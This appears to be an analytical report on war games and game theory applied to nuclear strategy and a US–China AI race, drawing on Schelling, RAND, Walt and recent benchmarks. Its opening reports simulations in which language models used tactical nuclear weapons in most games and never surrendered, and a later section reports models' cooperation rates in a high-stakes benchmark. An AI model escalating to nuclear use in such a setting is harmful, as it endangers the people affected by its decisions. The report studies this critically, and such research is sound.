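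Kenneth Payne tested newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), pitting GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and no model chose to surrender. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but became much more aggressive when it faced a deadline. Pauly's officials were far more reluctant to use nuclear weapons, although the two sets of games differed in their scenarios, available options and criteria for winning.

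Small changes in the instructions can also change the result. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), Elbaum and Panter added two simple, non-technical interventions to an existing war game and substantially reduced escalation. A matrix gives the same answer whatever the players are called, but in a 2025 benchmark of foreign policy decisions, Benjamin Jensen and colleagues found that models often recommended less escalation to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain.

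Some exercises now include AI players. On 21 July 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, had members of two House committees play the United States against an AI agent playing China. According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, the agent had been trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. It may be good at imitating how China attacks, but a record of attacks leaves out the occasions when Beijing considered one and decided against it, so the agent may be a poor guide to when China would hold back.

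### How much weight the results can bear

The Robot Insurgency exercises show most of the problems. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials, and only seven of those had been principals, the people who would attend such a meeting. In the third run, 11 of the 12 participants were analysts, most of them junior. Smith and colleagues made small changes to the scenario between runs. RAND analysts who had watched the sessions then reviewed the notes and picked out the issues on which decisions seemed to depend. The exercises had no second version of the scenario for comparison, such as one in which investigators identified the attacker at once.

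Scenario design also determines much of what players talk about. The organisers withheld the attacker's identity and asked about it in the first turn, so it isn't surprising that every group discussed it. They also deliberately emphasised the loss of control over AI. The finding that possible responses excluded one another is more informative, because the players had to work that out themselves.

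Researchers can use control groups if they run enough games. Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues ran a nuclear crisis game with 580 players between 2018 and 2020. They varied whether teams could attack the enemy's nuclear command systems and whether the teams' own systems were vulnerable, so they could trace differences between the versions to those features. Four runs with a changing scenario can't support this kind of comparison.

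There is some evidence that role-play can predict decisions. Kesten Green (2002) gave people descriptions of six real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute, without telling them how the conflicts ended. People who judged what would happen were right 28% of the time, while groups who acted out the roles were right 64% of the time. But those conflicts involved a few parties and a short list of possible outcomes, and Green knew how each had ended. An exercise about AGI covers institutions that may not exist yet and a technology that nobody has seen, and no one can check its predictions against a known outcome.

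It is a mistake to read probabilities off the results of role-play exercises. Suppose players reach a US–China agreement in four of six runs. Even if the runs were a random sample of possible futures, the true chance of an agreement could be anywhere from about 22% to 96%. They aren't a random sample, because the same people wrote every opening. A hundred more runs would only show more precisely how players react to that scenario. Girven says the goal of RAND's series is preparedness, not prediction.

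Some reports draw stronger conclusions from role-play than the method supports. *AI National Security Scenarios*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, is based on a full-day exercise held with Canada's Privy Council Office in spring 2025. It calls its findings preliminary but urges governments to act immediately, partly on the grounds that the worst scenarios are becoming more plausible. They may be, but a day of role-play can't establish that. *Looking Beyond the Government’s Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) is more cautious, using five exercises as one source alongside interviews and published research.

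Exercises are more reliable for uncovering an option or a confusion, because a single run is enough to reveal either. If experienced officials can't say which control systems the government can switch off, someone should find out, even if the robot insurgency in the scenario is very unlikely.

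## What did game theory contribute to Cold War nuclear strategy, and what did its critics show?

O'Neill (1990), in *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War*, calls it a myth that American nuclear strategy came from game theory. Popular histories often make this claim, including Nautilus' *Why Hasn't the World Been Destroyed in a Nuclear War Yet*, and the historian Lawrence Freedman wrote in 1983 that, until the mid-1960s, no serious strategist could do without matrices. When O'Neill followed up the works cited as evidence, he mostly found war games, studies of submarine search and comparisons with poker. Some writers did draw matrices, but they guessed how likely the enemy was to attack instead of deriving it from the enemy's incentives. Hardly anyone had stated exact assumptions and worked out each side's best strategy, which is O'Neill's test for a game model.

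Strategists could borrow the language of games without deriving anything from a game, so the two kinds of influence need separate evidence.

### Duels at RAND

RAND took game theory seriously at first. John Williams, who played in the hundred-round experiment of 1950, pushed his mathematicians to model air combat. Weintraub (2016) describes this work in *Game Theory and Cold War Rationality*, a review of two histories, Erickson's *The World the Game Theorists Made* and *How Reason Almost Lost Its Mind*, which Erickson wrote with five colleagues.

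A typical problem was the duel. Two aircraft approach each other with one shot each, and their accuracy rises steadily from 0 to 100% as they get closer. If each pilot can tell when the other has fired, both should fire when their accuracy reaches 50%. A pilot who fires earlier and misses will certainly be hit later, and one who waits longer lets the other fire first with a better than even chance of hitting. If neither can tell, each should fire at a random moment, but never before accuracy reaches one third.

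This result suits air combat because one pilot's gain is the other's loss, but in a nuclear war both sides can lose almost everything. Weintraub reports that systems analysis, which compares the costs and effects of whole weapons programmes, had come to dominate RAND's work by the 1960s. Erickson describes what survived of game theory as a loose cluster of metaphors, notations and techniques.

The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency also paid Robert Aumann and other theorists to study arms control bargaining in the 1960s. According to O'Neill, their papers founded the theory of repeated games with incomplete information but were too abstract to influence mainstream political analysis.

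### Schelling and the threat nobody would carry out

The basic difficulty with nuclear deterrence is that a country whose cities are already in ruins gains nothing by destroying the attacker's. If both sides know this, the threat to retaliate isn't believable, and striking first may look attractive. John von Neumann urged an early attack on the Soviet Union. *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn't Occur* (Field, 2014) interprets his argument as a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which attacking is the dominant strategy, though O'Neill says von Neumann kept game concepts out of his thinking on international affairs. Near his death in 1957, von Neumann said he was "absolutely certain" that there would be a nuclear war.

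Thomas Schelling looked for ways to make threats believable. According to Freedman's *Social Science and the Cold War* (2015), Schelling's ideas came from the economics of trade policy and of markets with a few large firms. His book *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, contains three ideas that strategists still use.

The first is commitment, which means gaining an advantage by giving up options. In the game of chicken from the start of this report, a driver who visibly removes the steering wheel can no longer swerve. The other driver then gets a payoff of 2 for swerving or 1 for crashing, and so swerves. But if both remove their steering wheels at the same moment, they crash.

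A focal point is a solution that people choose because they expect others to choose it. Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two couldn't communicate, and many chose Grand Central Station at noon. He thought the line between conventional and nuclear weapons worked similarly, because once an army has crossed it there is no other obvious place to stop. Zagare and Slantchev report the objection that focal points are subjective and so lie outside game theory. Field objects that not using nuclear weapons isn't an equilibrium of a prisoner's dilemma, but whether the game is a prisoner's dilemma depends on the payoffs. If a first strike leaves the victim able to retaliate, and the attacker expects retaliation, the game may be a stag hunt in which mutual restraint is stable.

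The third idea is the threat that leaves something to chance. A state that can't credibly threaten to start a nuclear war may still credibly do something that might start one by accident. Suppose that winning a dispute is worth 10 to country A, backing down is worth 0 and war is worth −90. A gains by standing firm if it expects B to yield, as long as the risk of war, r, satisfies

10(1 − r) − 90r > 0,

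so r must be below 10%. If winning is worth only 4 to B and war −96, B's limit is 4%. By creating a 5% risk of war, A can make B back down without ever threatening to start a war deliberately. But A has to know both limits, and nobody can measure them. Daniel Ellsberg worked on the same problem at RAND, and in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968) he concluded that successful blackmail is an art, because people's estimates of payoffs and risks are subjective.

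Schelling did build one formal model that passes O'Neill's test. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) asks whether two rational players' fears of attack could reinforce each other. The earlier stag hunt with R = 6, T = 5, P = 3 and S = 1 illustrates his argument. In that game, each side should hold back only if it is at least two-thirds sure that the other will. Suppose each side thinks there is a chance α that the other will attack irrationally. If α is 30%, peace is possible. If α is 35%, each side can be at most 65% sure that the other will hold back, so both attack, although neither wants a war.

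In the model, if each side protects its bombers and missiles well enough to raise the payoff of being attacked first from 1 to 2, peace is possible until α reaches 50%. This was an argument for protecting both sides' weapons, although protecting an enemy's weapons seems strange if war is only a contest.

Schelling wrote in *The Strategy of Conflict* that nobody could work out the principles of successful play by purely formal deduction, and that part of the subject had to be empirical. He didn't claim to have derived nuclear strategy from mathematics. In *Understanding Schellings Nuclear Paradigms with Francis J. Gavin* (Texas National Security Review, 2026), Gavin remarks that Schelling derided game theory in his Nobel speech. At a 2006 symposium, Schelling wondered whether he "was then or ever had been a game theorist".

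### Snyder's two games

According to O'Neill, no one defined the familiar chicken matrix until Anatol Rapoport did in 1965. Bertrand Russell had compared the arms race to a teenagers' driving dare in 1957, and Schelling and others took up the comparison. Russell and Rapoport were both peace activists.

In a 1971 article, Glenn Snyder asked which parts of international politics resemble a prisoner's dilemma and which resemble chicken. He associated arms races with the prisoner's dilemma, because states arm for fear of exploitation even when they would welcome mutual restraint. He associated crises with chicken, because each side tries to make the other give way. Credibility matters in both games, but a state needs others to believe its promises in a prisoner's dilemma and its threats in chicken.

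Whether Schelling's commitment tactics work therefore depends on the game. A commitment to race wins in chicken if the other side hasn't committed first. In a prisoner's dilemma it achieves nothing, because the rival would race anyway, and it may ruin a later attempt to build trust. Snyder's later work with Paul Diesing showed that real crises don't all resemble chicken, and that the two sides in one crisis can rank the outcomes differently.

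Zagare and Slantchev point to a deeper tension in this literature. Theorists of crisis bargaining assumed that a state could use the threat of nuclear war for political advantage, while theorists of deterrence, often the same people, started from the premise that such a war would be absurd.

### What officials used

O'Neill's best evidence comes from people who knew the strategists. Hedley Bull wrote in 1967 that most civilian strategists made no use of game theory and couldn't have explained it. Donald Brennan of the Hudson Institute estimated in 1965 that the institute's reports would fill twenty feet of shelf, and that the pages discussing any concept from game theory could be counted on one hand. Only two of the 177 nuclear strategists outside government surveyed in 1971 were mathematicians.

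The Air Force's change of mind about counterforce (aiming at military targets instead of cities) suggests that even informal strategic arguments had limited influence. In 1958 its chief of staff, Thomas White, complained about "niceties in nuclear warfare", but two years later he supported the idea. Field finds no sign that a RAND paper persuaded him. The Navy was about to deploy Polaris missiles, which were hard to destroy because they were on submarines, but were too inaccurate to hit much except cities. Counterforce gave the Air Force, whose weapons were more accurate, a job the Navy couldn't do.

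*How Reason Almost Lost Its Mind*, by Erickson and colleagues, examines a "Cold War rationality" that tried to replace judgment with formal rules and covered much more than game theory. According to the publisher's summary, decision makers used this picture of rationality. One of the best-documented cases is the planning of the Berlin airlift of 1948–49, which contributed to the mathematics of allocating scarce resources. So O'Neill's claim that almost nobody solved a game to make nuclear policy is compatible with Erickson and colleagues' claim that officials valued calculation.

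Schelling's influence came through his prose and his friends. According to War on the Rocks, his views carried weight with officials. He ran war games at Camp David in September 1961, during the Berlin crisis, with players including Henry Kissinger and McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser. However hard he provoked them, neither team would use nuclear weapons. Watching officials play thus provided evidence against the prediction that rational states must strike first.

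### Locks on the weapons

Strategic reasoning plausibly helped to control nuclear weapons. In 1959 Albert Wohlstetter and Henry Rowen recommended in RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* that the United States disperse its bombers, so that a surprise attack couldn't destroy them together, and harden more of its forces. They saw that having more weapons in more places would make an accident more likely, so they also suggested locks that would open only with a code from a responsible command.

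In June 1962 President Kennedy signed National Security Action Memorandum 160, which ordered such locks for the nuclear weapons assigned to NATO forces. The order came after the advice, but the two documents don't prove that one caused the other. Members of Congress had also toured European bases and been alarmed by how loosely the weapons were guarded, and the weapons laboratories were working on the locks. Still, the argument was sound, and Wohlstetter and Rowen didn't need to solve a game to make it. In terms of Schelling's model, dispersal raises the payoff of a country that has been attacked, and locks reduce the chance of an attack that no government ordered.

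### Three weeks of bombing

Vietnam is the clearest case of strategic ideas misleading policymakers. Schelling had recommended his friend John McNaughton for a Pentagon post. In 1964 Bundy asked McNaughton for a plan of action against North Vietnam, and McNaughton drew on Schelling's ideas about limited war to propose raising the pressure in steps until Hanoi changed its behaviour.

Field describes McNaughton's visit to Schelling to plan the bombing. The two men asked what they wanted North Vietnam to do, how bombing would make it do that, how Washington would know, and what would stop Hanoi from returning to its old behaviour afterwards. They couldn't answer any of these questions. Schelling advised McNaughton to limit the bombing to three weeks. The campaign, Rolling Thunder, began in March 1965 and lasted more than three and a half years. If anything, it hardened North Vietnam's will.

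Field's account of the meeting is second-hand, but the Pentagon Papers contain a memorandum McNaughton wrote on 24 March 1965, about three weeks after the bombing began. He put American aims at 70% to avoid a humiliating defeat, 20% to keep South Vietnam from China and 10% to give its people a freer life. He could state Washington's preferences in percentages, but the plan depended on Hanoi's preferences, which nobody knew. A formal model would have needed a number for how much Hanoi valued unification. Looking for that number might have made officials notice that they didn't know it, but an analyst could also have guessed. Results from the Pentagon's Sigma war games had suggested in 1964 that bombing might not break Hanoi's will, and officials went ahead anyway.

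### Rapoport and Green on what the numbers hide

Zagare (2017), in *Explaining the Long Peace*, notes that leading game theorists were among the first to object to these uses of game theory. They included Oskar Morgenstern, one of the field's founders, and Rapoport, who used the prisoner's dilemma in his own experiments.

Rapoport's *Strategy and Conscience* (1964) is partly a moral argument. Once an analyst has entered −100 as the payoff for nuclear war, the rest is arithmetic, and the number hides the decision about how many deaths are worth how much political gain. He also thought that having a formal theory of conflict encouraged people to expect a technical solution to nuclear dilemmas. In an earlier review of Schelling, he had complained that strategists happily advised calculated risks based on bluff and intimidation but had no word for risks based on trust.

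The historical record gives him some support. In 1961 William Kaufmann of RAND briefed General Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, on sparing Soviet cities. Power replied that if two Americans and one Russian were left at the end, "we win". He was judging the war by relative survival, and payoffs based on that judgment would have looked as neutral in a matrix as any others. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a study of RAND's archives, finds that RAND's analysts largely kept moral language out of their work, although the files of one division show analysts reflecting on ethics.

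But Power reached his view without a matrix, and writing down a payoff can also force a person to defend it. In an angry review of Rapoport's book, Schelling complained that Rapoport had treated all strategists alike and hadn't asked them what they thought. Field thinks the two men largely agreed about the limits of formal theory. Rapoport is most convincing on the choice of payoffs, and less so when he blames game theory for a hardness that many generals already had.

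Philip Green argued in *Deadly Logic* (1966) that deterrence theorists presented political guesses as science. *Social Scientists and Nuclear Deterrence*, an essay in the magazine Dissent, criticises Herman Kahn and Schelling on similar grounds, arguing that Kahn's assumptions should not be treated as data and that Schelling's work moved steadily from academic theory to policy.

The American war plan in force from April 1961 came with an estimate that a full pre-emptive strike would kill 285 million Russians and Chinese. The planners had counted only deaths from blast, leaving out fire, radiation, fallout and everyone in Eastern Europe. A fuller estimate was closer to 1 billion, so the precise figure was misleading. But it came from target planning that used no game theory, so Green's warning applies to quantitative analysis in general. Critics could correct the figure because they could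 find out what the planners had counted, whereas a general's intuition is harder to check in this way.

### The debate of 1989

Later critics asked whether deterrence theory was true. In January 1989 the journal World Politics published a set of articles on rational deterrence theory. The theory holds, roughly, that a state won't attack if it expects to lose more than it would gain, so a defender needs enough force and a believable threat to use it.

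Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein argued that leaders in crises often don't reason in this way. They studied cases where a state attacked even though the defender was strong and committed. Egypt knew in 1973 that Israel was militarily stronger, but President Sadat thought he couldn't accept the loss of Sinai and faced growing pressure at home, so he looked for a limited attack that might work. Leaders in such positions may convince themselves that a risky plan will succeed, and a stronger threat can make them feel more desperate.

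Christopher Achen and Duncan Snidal replied that deterrence theory describes what states do on average and isn't meant to describe how leaders think. They also objected that people who study crises look mainly at cases where deterrence has already failed or is about to.

Suppose a defender's believable threat reduces the chance that a rival attacks from 40% to 5%. If defenders make such threats in 900 of 1,000 disputes, there would be 45 attacks despite a threat and 40 without one. A scholar who studied only those 85 attacks would find that more than half happened despite a believable threat, and might wrongly conclude that threats don't work.

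This is a strong reply to anyone who uses case studies to measure how often deterrence works, but a weaker one to Lebow and Stein's explanation of the failures, because a government can't tell from a theory of averages whether it is facing one of the 45. Successes are also hard to count, since a rival that didn't attack may never have wanted to. When Paul Huth and Bruce Russett compiled a list of cases to test deterrence statistically, Lebow and Stein rejected most of the cases.

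Averages are even less useful for nuclear war. If the annual risk were 1%, there would still be a 67% chance of avoiding one for 40 years. So we can't tell from the absence of nuclear war during the Cold War whether deterrence was reliable or was dangerous and happened not to fail.

Robert Jervis, in the same issue and in earlier work, argued that much of the explanation lies in what deterrence theory takes as given. A model can show what a state will do if it values a territory at 10 and war at −90, but not why it holds those values or whether a threat will change them. O'Neill replies that modellers can choose any players and motives they like, citing games with electorates and arms industries as players and one in which leaders act from anger and fear. That is true, but Jervis's point still holds because modellers have to get the motives from somewhere. O'Neill himself reports that Frank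 Zagare derived a prisoner's dilemma from a set of assumptions about mutual deterrence, and that Steven Brams and Marc Kilgour, who disputed those assumptions, arrived at chicken.

### What incomplete information added

Models with incomplete information addressed some of the critics' objections, because they let each side be unsure of the other's motives and learn from the other's actions. In the late 1980s Robert Powell modelled Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance as a game in which each side gradually learns how much risk the other will run. He defined "resolve", a word strategists had used loosely, as a ratio of payoffs, much like the 10% and 4% limits above. He also found conditions under which neither side would challenge the other.

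In Powell's model, the irrational punishment that no government would choose happens by chance, and he agreed that this didn't really solve the credibility problem. Zagare and Kilgour later dropped the assumption that retaliation is always the worse choice, and let each side doubt whether the other would prefer to retaliate. Deterrence can then be rational, but its success depends on each side's beliefs about the other's preferences, which have to be estimated.

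Jervis had asked why, if a weak state has the most reason to look tough, others don't take tough behaviour as a sign of weakness. Barry Nalebuff's model of this puzzle, as O'Neill presents it, gives a state a benefit of 0.25 for acting tough and a cost c between 0 and 1 that only the state knows. Observers initially consider every cost in that range equally likely. The state also gains 0.5 × (1 − the cost that observers attribute to it), so it wants them to think its cost is low.

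- If observers expect only strong states to act, those with costs below 0.5 do so. Observers then attribute an average cost of 0.25 to states that act and 0.75 to states that don't, and toughness improves a state's reputation.
- If observers think that only a desperately weak state would act, they attribute a cost of 1 to anyone who does. No state then acts, so nothing happens to correct the belief.

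Both are equilibria with the same payoffs. Theorists can rule out the second by assuming that observers reason more carefully, since a state with a cost above 0.5 could never gain by acting. Whether real governments reason so carefully is a historical question, which O'Neill thinks political scientists have neglected. He says the few studies of the evidence, such as one on American signals during the Vietnam War, don't support the elaborate military signals that governments have used to show resolve.

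Writers on AI still borrow from Cold War strategy but disagree about how much of it applies. Kluth's column on nuclear metaphors applies three games in turn but doesn't use Snyder's distinction between arms races and crises. If Hunter Ash is right that a country without AGI has nothing to retaliate with, Schelling's remedy of protecting both sides' retaliatory forces has no obvious equivalent for AI. The pre-emptive attacks on superintelligence projects that Katzke and Futerman warn of are closer to the reciprocal fear that Schelling modelled. Even if his model fits, its results depend on how likely each government thinks an attack is, which Cold War strategists never found a reliable way to estimate.

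## Are simple games useful for prediction or only for clarifying disagreements?

Someone might draw a matrix of the US–China race to forecast what the two governments will do, or only to find out where two people's assumptions differ. The matrix can do one of these well and the other badly.

### What would count as failure?

In 1953 the economist Milton Friedman argued that we should judge a theory by its predictions, however unrealistic its assumptions. An expert billiards player doesn't solve equations, but we can predict his shots by assuming that he does. On this view, a matrix can treat Washington as a single mind, but it fails if governments don't do what it predicts. A prisoner's dilemma, a deadlock and a stag hunt without trust all predict a race, so seeing a race wouldn't show which game applies. A better test would be to give one side strong evidence that the other had stopped.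 Only the stag hunt predicts that the first side would then stop too.

The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein compares economic models to fables. Nobody tests a fable against data, and its animals don't have to behave like real ones. A payoff matrix of the AI race fails as a fable if readers learn nothing from it about real rivalries or mistake its moral for policy advice.

Robert Sugden's *Credible Worlds* (2000) asks why Thomas Schelling's model of segregation tells us anything about real cities. In that model, coins on a grid move if too few of their neighbours are like them, and even mild preferences produce sharply divided neighbourhoods. Sugden answers that the grid is an invented world that could be real, so we can reason from it to an actual city much as we reason from one city to another. This reasoning fails for RAND's two-country model where its world is hard to believe. For example,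 both countries suffer the full harm of rushing even if the cautious one gets to AGI first.

Allan Gibbard and Hal Varian wrote in 1978 that some economic models are caricatures, which deliberately exaggerate one feature to show its effects. One way to check a caricature is to try a different distortion and see whether the conclusion still holds. RAND's model exaggerates the importance of coming first by allowing exactly one winner. With c = 1, a 60% chance of a near-tie was enough to turn its prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, so the prisoner's dilemma result depended on the exaggeration.

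### Much precision, few tested claims

Walt (1999), in *Rigor or Rigor Mortis?*, thought that formal models in security studies did well on precision but not on originality or fit with the evidence. He wrote that in a formal model "an equilibrium is a prediction". He exempted people who use the prisoner's dilemma as an analogy, so his criticism applies less to Axios' one-sentence version than to models like RAND's, which an analyst solves for equilibria.

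Walt found that elaborate models often led to familiar conclusions. One sophisticated model of crisis bargaining implied, among other things, that states don't start a crisis when they strongly believe the other side has the advantage. He also found that only 35 of the 89 formal articles published in four leading journals between 1989 and 1998 contained systematic evidence.

Walt thought that even the tests were often weak. In *War and Reason* (1992), Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and David Lalman tested a model with eight possible outcomes, from negotiation to war, on 707 pairs of European states. For each outcome, they checked only whether it had occurred when the model predicted it. If the model predicts negotiation and a war breaks out, the test of whether one state gives in to the other counts this as a success, because the state wasn't predicted to give in and didn't. In the table for that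 test, the state neither gave in nor was expected to in 442 pairs, and Walt objected that this category mixed correct predictions with wrong ones.

The same book's case study of the Sino-Indian war of 1962 had a different problem. The model implied that democracies, fearing exploitation, may strike first against dictatorships. But by the book's account, China behaved as the model implied a democracy would, and India behaved like the dictatorship.

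Walt also noticed that war was impossible without uncertainty in one model, while in another, misperception was neither necessary nor sufficient for deterrence to fail. He concluded that a modeller can build a model to produce any result. The AI literature gives this some support, since analysts have modelled the same two countries as playing a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt and several other games.

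Donald Green and Ian Shapiro had made a wider charge in *Pathologies of Rational Choice Theory* (1994), which examined research on American politics. They argued that the theory had taught political scientists little that was both new and true, partly because its users adjusted it after the fact. Voting is the standard example. One vote almost never decides a national election, so a self-interested citizen who finds voting even slightly inconvenient should stay at home. Millions vote anyway, and theorists explained this by adding a sense of duty to the payoffs. An analyst could rescue an AI matrix in the same way. If a country holds back when the matrix predicts it will race, the analyst can conclude that R was higher than first thought.

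Defenders replied that the theory predicts changes better than levels. For example, it predicts that fewer people will vote when voting becomes harder. The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle added that critics can't expect scholars to give up a theory without offering a better one. The first reply suggests a more reasonable test for game models of AI governance. Nobody should expect a matrix to predict how fast a country develops AI, but it might predict whether the country slows down after c rises.

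### The replies to Walt

Powell's *The Modeling Enterprise and Security Studies* compares formal models to an accounting standard because they make an argument easier to inspect. His best example is a dispute with Walt over one of Powell's articles. Powell had found that the cost of fighting determines whether states cooperate, and Walt said this was essentially the old idea of the offence–defence balance, which is how much better it is to attack than to be attacked.

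Suppose winning a war is worth 1, and a state wins 60% of the time if it attacks and 40% if the other side attacks. If fighting lowers each side's payoff by 0.1, attacking is worth 0.5 and being attacked is worth 0.3. With a reduction of 0.3, attacking is worth 0.3 and being attacked is worth 0.1. War is now less attractive, but the advantage of attacking is still 0.2. Someone analysing AI can similarly confuse the danger of a race with the advantage of rushing. RAND's c measures the danger, and (0.5 − x)(A − B) measures the advantage.

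Bueno de Mesquita and Morrow, in *Sorting Through the Wealth of Notions*, argue that logical consistency has to come before Walt's other two criteria, because any conclusion follows from a theory that contradicts itself, and no evidence could then count against it. They report that they and a colleague once published a surprising equilibrium that turned out to result from a mathematical error, which was found because they had stated all their assumptions. They also cite Powell's discovery that Schelling's account of the reciprocal fear of surprise attack depended on an unstated assumption. Powell showed that if either side can end a nuclear crisis by giving up what is at stake, war can happen only by accident.

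Some predictions from game models have also been tested. James Morrow, for example, found that American presidents were more likely to offer the Soviet Union significant arms control concessions when the economy threatened their re-election. This is useful for AI diplomacy, but the prediction came from a model that included domestic politics, which two-country AI matrices leave out.

Powell drew the opposite conclusion from Walt's count. He thought that if about 40% of the articles contained systematic tests, modellers did care about evidence. He also pointed out that some of the most influential informal work had none. Niou and Ordeshook, in *Return of the Luddites*, rejected many of Walt's arguments but conceded that formal work on security seldom starts from a well-documented regularity that needs explaining. Elman, reviewing Powell's 1999 book *In the Shadow of Power*, called the exchange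 "acrimonious" and thought that each camp was often really addressing its own supporters.

The modellers have the stronger argument on consistency, but a consistent model can still make wrong predictions. Powell's comparison of models to an accounting standard defends them mainly as a tool for clarification, because such a standard helps people see what an argument assumes.

### The forecasting record

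Bueno de Mesquita has also used game theory to forecast political decisions, and says his forecasts have been right about 90% of the time. His method differs greatly from a two-player matrix. Experts list everyone with a stake in a decision and estimate where each stands on a numerical scale, how much influence each has and how much each cares. A computer then simulates rounds of bargaining to predict the outcome.

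The 90% figure comes from Stanley Feder's report on the CIA's use of the model in the 1980s. Feder found that conventional analysis was right about as often, but that the model's forecasts were more specific and hit the exact outcome about twice as often. Part of the credit belongs to the experts who supplied the estimates, and outsiders can't examine most of the forecasts.

*The European Union Decides* (2006), an independent comparison by Robert Thomson, Frans Stokman and colleagues, tested many bargaining models on disputes over European laws, including one derived from Bueno de Mesquita's. A simple average of the participants' positions, weighted by their influence and how much each cared, predicted the outcomes more accurately than most of the other models.

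To see how such an average works, take a scale from 0 (no limits on AI) to 100 (a binding pause), with invented figures:

| Participant | Position | Influence | How much it cares | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House | 10 | 100 | 0.6 | 60 |
| AI companies | 40 | 50 | 0.9 | 45 |
| Congress | 60 | 60 | 0.5 | 30 |

The weighted average is about 31, which corresponds to weak limits. Anyone forecasting American policy should check whether a more sophisticated model does better.

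The most direct test of game theorists' predictions is a 2002 study of six real conflicts by Kesten Green (not the Green of *Pathologies*). Green gave descriptions of the conflicts to 21 game theorists, who were right 37% of the time, compared with 28% for unaided judgment and 64% for role-play. Knowing game theory helped much less than acting out the roles. The game theorists may not have solved a formal game for each conflict, so the study tests their expertise more than the theory.

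None of these studies tested a two-by-two matrix of a rivalry that lasts for years and ends with an unprecedented technology. Bueno de Mesquita's method forecasts decisions due soon, on questions that experts can describe, and the results can be checked within months. Even if we accept the 90% figure, the forecasting record is therefore no reason to trust an AI matrix as a forecast.

### Two people and four numbers

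Clarification is easier to demonstrate. Suppose Owen wants the United States to accelerate and Ruth wants an agreement with China to hold back. They assume that they disagree about how dangerous AI is. When they write down their estimates for RAND's model, they get:

| Term | Owen | Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| A, payoff for coming first | 10 | 10 |
| B, payoff for coming second | 2 | 7 |
| x, chance that the cautious country wins | 0.2 | 0.3 |
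| c, shared cost of rushing | 1 | 1.5 |

Owen's gain from speeding up is (0.5 − 0.2)(10 − 2) = 2.4, well above his c, so he sees a prisoner's dilemma. Ruth's gain is (0.5 − 0.3)(10 − 7) = 0.6, below her c, so she sees a stag hunt.

They now swap one estimate at a time. The numbers below are the gain from accelerating alone minus c, so a positive number means a prisoner's dilemma and a negative one a stag hunt:

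| Change | Owen | Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| None | +1.4 | −0.9 |
| Adopts the other's c | +0.9 | −0.4 |
| Adopts the other's x | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| Adopts the other's B | −0.1 | +0.1 |

Their crux, the question whose answer would change their minds, is the value of B. If Owen accepted both Ruth's c and her x, he would still see a prisoner's dilemma (+0.1), and if Ruth accepted both of his, she would still see a stag hunt (−0.1). They could have spent the evening arguing about the danger of AI without resolving their disagreement.

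To assess B, Owen and Ruth need to know how quickly the second country could get the first country's AGI. Ruth can point to DeepSeek, which matched the approach of OpenAI's o1 within four months. Owen can reply that the American government took two Anthropic models off the market in June 2026, and that a government that does this to today's models might never let China use AGI. RAND also cites an estimate that AI could be worth $17.1 trillion to $25.6 trillion a year worldwide, but this doesn't help much, because Owen and Ruth disagree about how the countries would divide the benefits.

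Part of B depends on values rather than evidence. If Owen thinks that living in a world led by the Chinese Communist Party would be terrible even if that world were rich, no study of how fast technology spreads will raise his B to 7. Ruth still benefits from learning that this is what worries him.

Agreement on B might not change Owen's vote either. With Ruth's B and his other numbers, he is in a stag hunt and should hold back only if he is at least 90% sure that China will too. Ruth, with her own numbers, needs to be only 40% sure. So trust in China could be a second crux, one that the four terms don't include.

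The same exercise works on published arguments. Katzke and Futerman expect superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage, which makes A − B very large, but they fear war and loss of control, which make c larger still. If Owen raised A to 22, his gain from speeding up would be 6, and c would have to exceed 6 to change his mind. His crux with them would then be c. They also warn that the race would undermine liberal democracy. Insofar as victory itself concentrates power within the winning country, that danger lowers A instead of raising c.

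Root is harder to fit in because the countries in RAND's model can't sabotage each other. If two people disagree about whether an attack on a rival's data centres is likely, they can't express that disagreement by choosing different values of A, B, x and c.

### Isolating one conflict of incentives

Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GT-HARMBENCH*, defend small games for their ability to isolate a single problem. They tested how language models behave in 1,535 high-stakes scenarios, each with the structure of one of six two-by-two games. They used only symmetric games, where both players face the same choices and payoffs. There are 144 two-by-two games in which both players rank the four outcomes without ties, but only 12 are symmetric, few enough to study one by one.

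They also argue that symmetric games help explain failures to cooperate. A regulator and a company differ in power and information, so if they fail to cooperate, an observer can't easily tell whether the cause was this difference or the basic problem that neither knew what the other would do. A symmetric game removes the difference and leaves the basic problem.

This is sensible, but sometimes the difference between the players matters. In RAND's model, a race begins if only one country's c is below the threshold, even though the other would have kept an agreement. A symmetric matrix can't represent that case.

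Their data also show that a real danger rarely corresponds to exactly one game. They asked a language model, GPT-5.1, to match 1,612 entries in a catalogue of AI risks to the six games. Only 604 involved strategic interaction between several parties, and those fitted three games each on average. GPT-5.1 then wrote a separate scenario for each match and rejected about 15% of them. In the scenario that treats autonomous weapons as a prisoner's dilemma, a defence minister says outright that arming while the rival holds back would be the best outcome. The scenario assumes this preference, so it doesn't show whether real defence ministers share it.

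The scenarios therefore give game theory ideal conditions for prediction, because they specify the payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemmas, Grok 4.1 Fast cooperated 2% of the time and Claude 4.5 Opus 98%, while the average for 15 models was 47%. The models may not have adopted the payoffs they were given, or may have given weight to the other player's. In either case, predicting defection from the payoff matrix alone would have been right almost every time for Grok but almost never for Claude.

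### When readers take the matrix for a forecast

RAND presents its model as a neutral way to compare strategies, but also suggests in the preface that "incentives will continue to be aligned with accelerated development" until countries design ways to coordinate. That is a forecast, and it depends on how large c is or how much the two countries trust each other, neither of which the study estimates.

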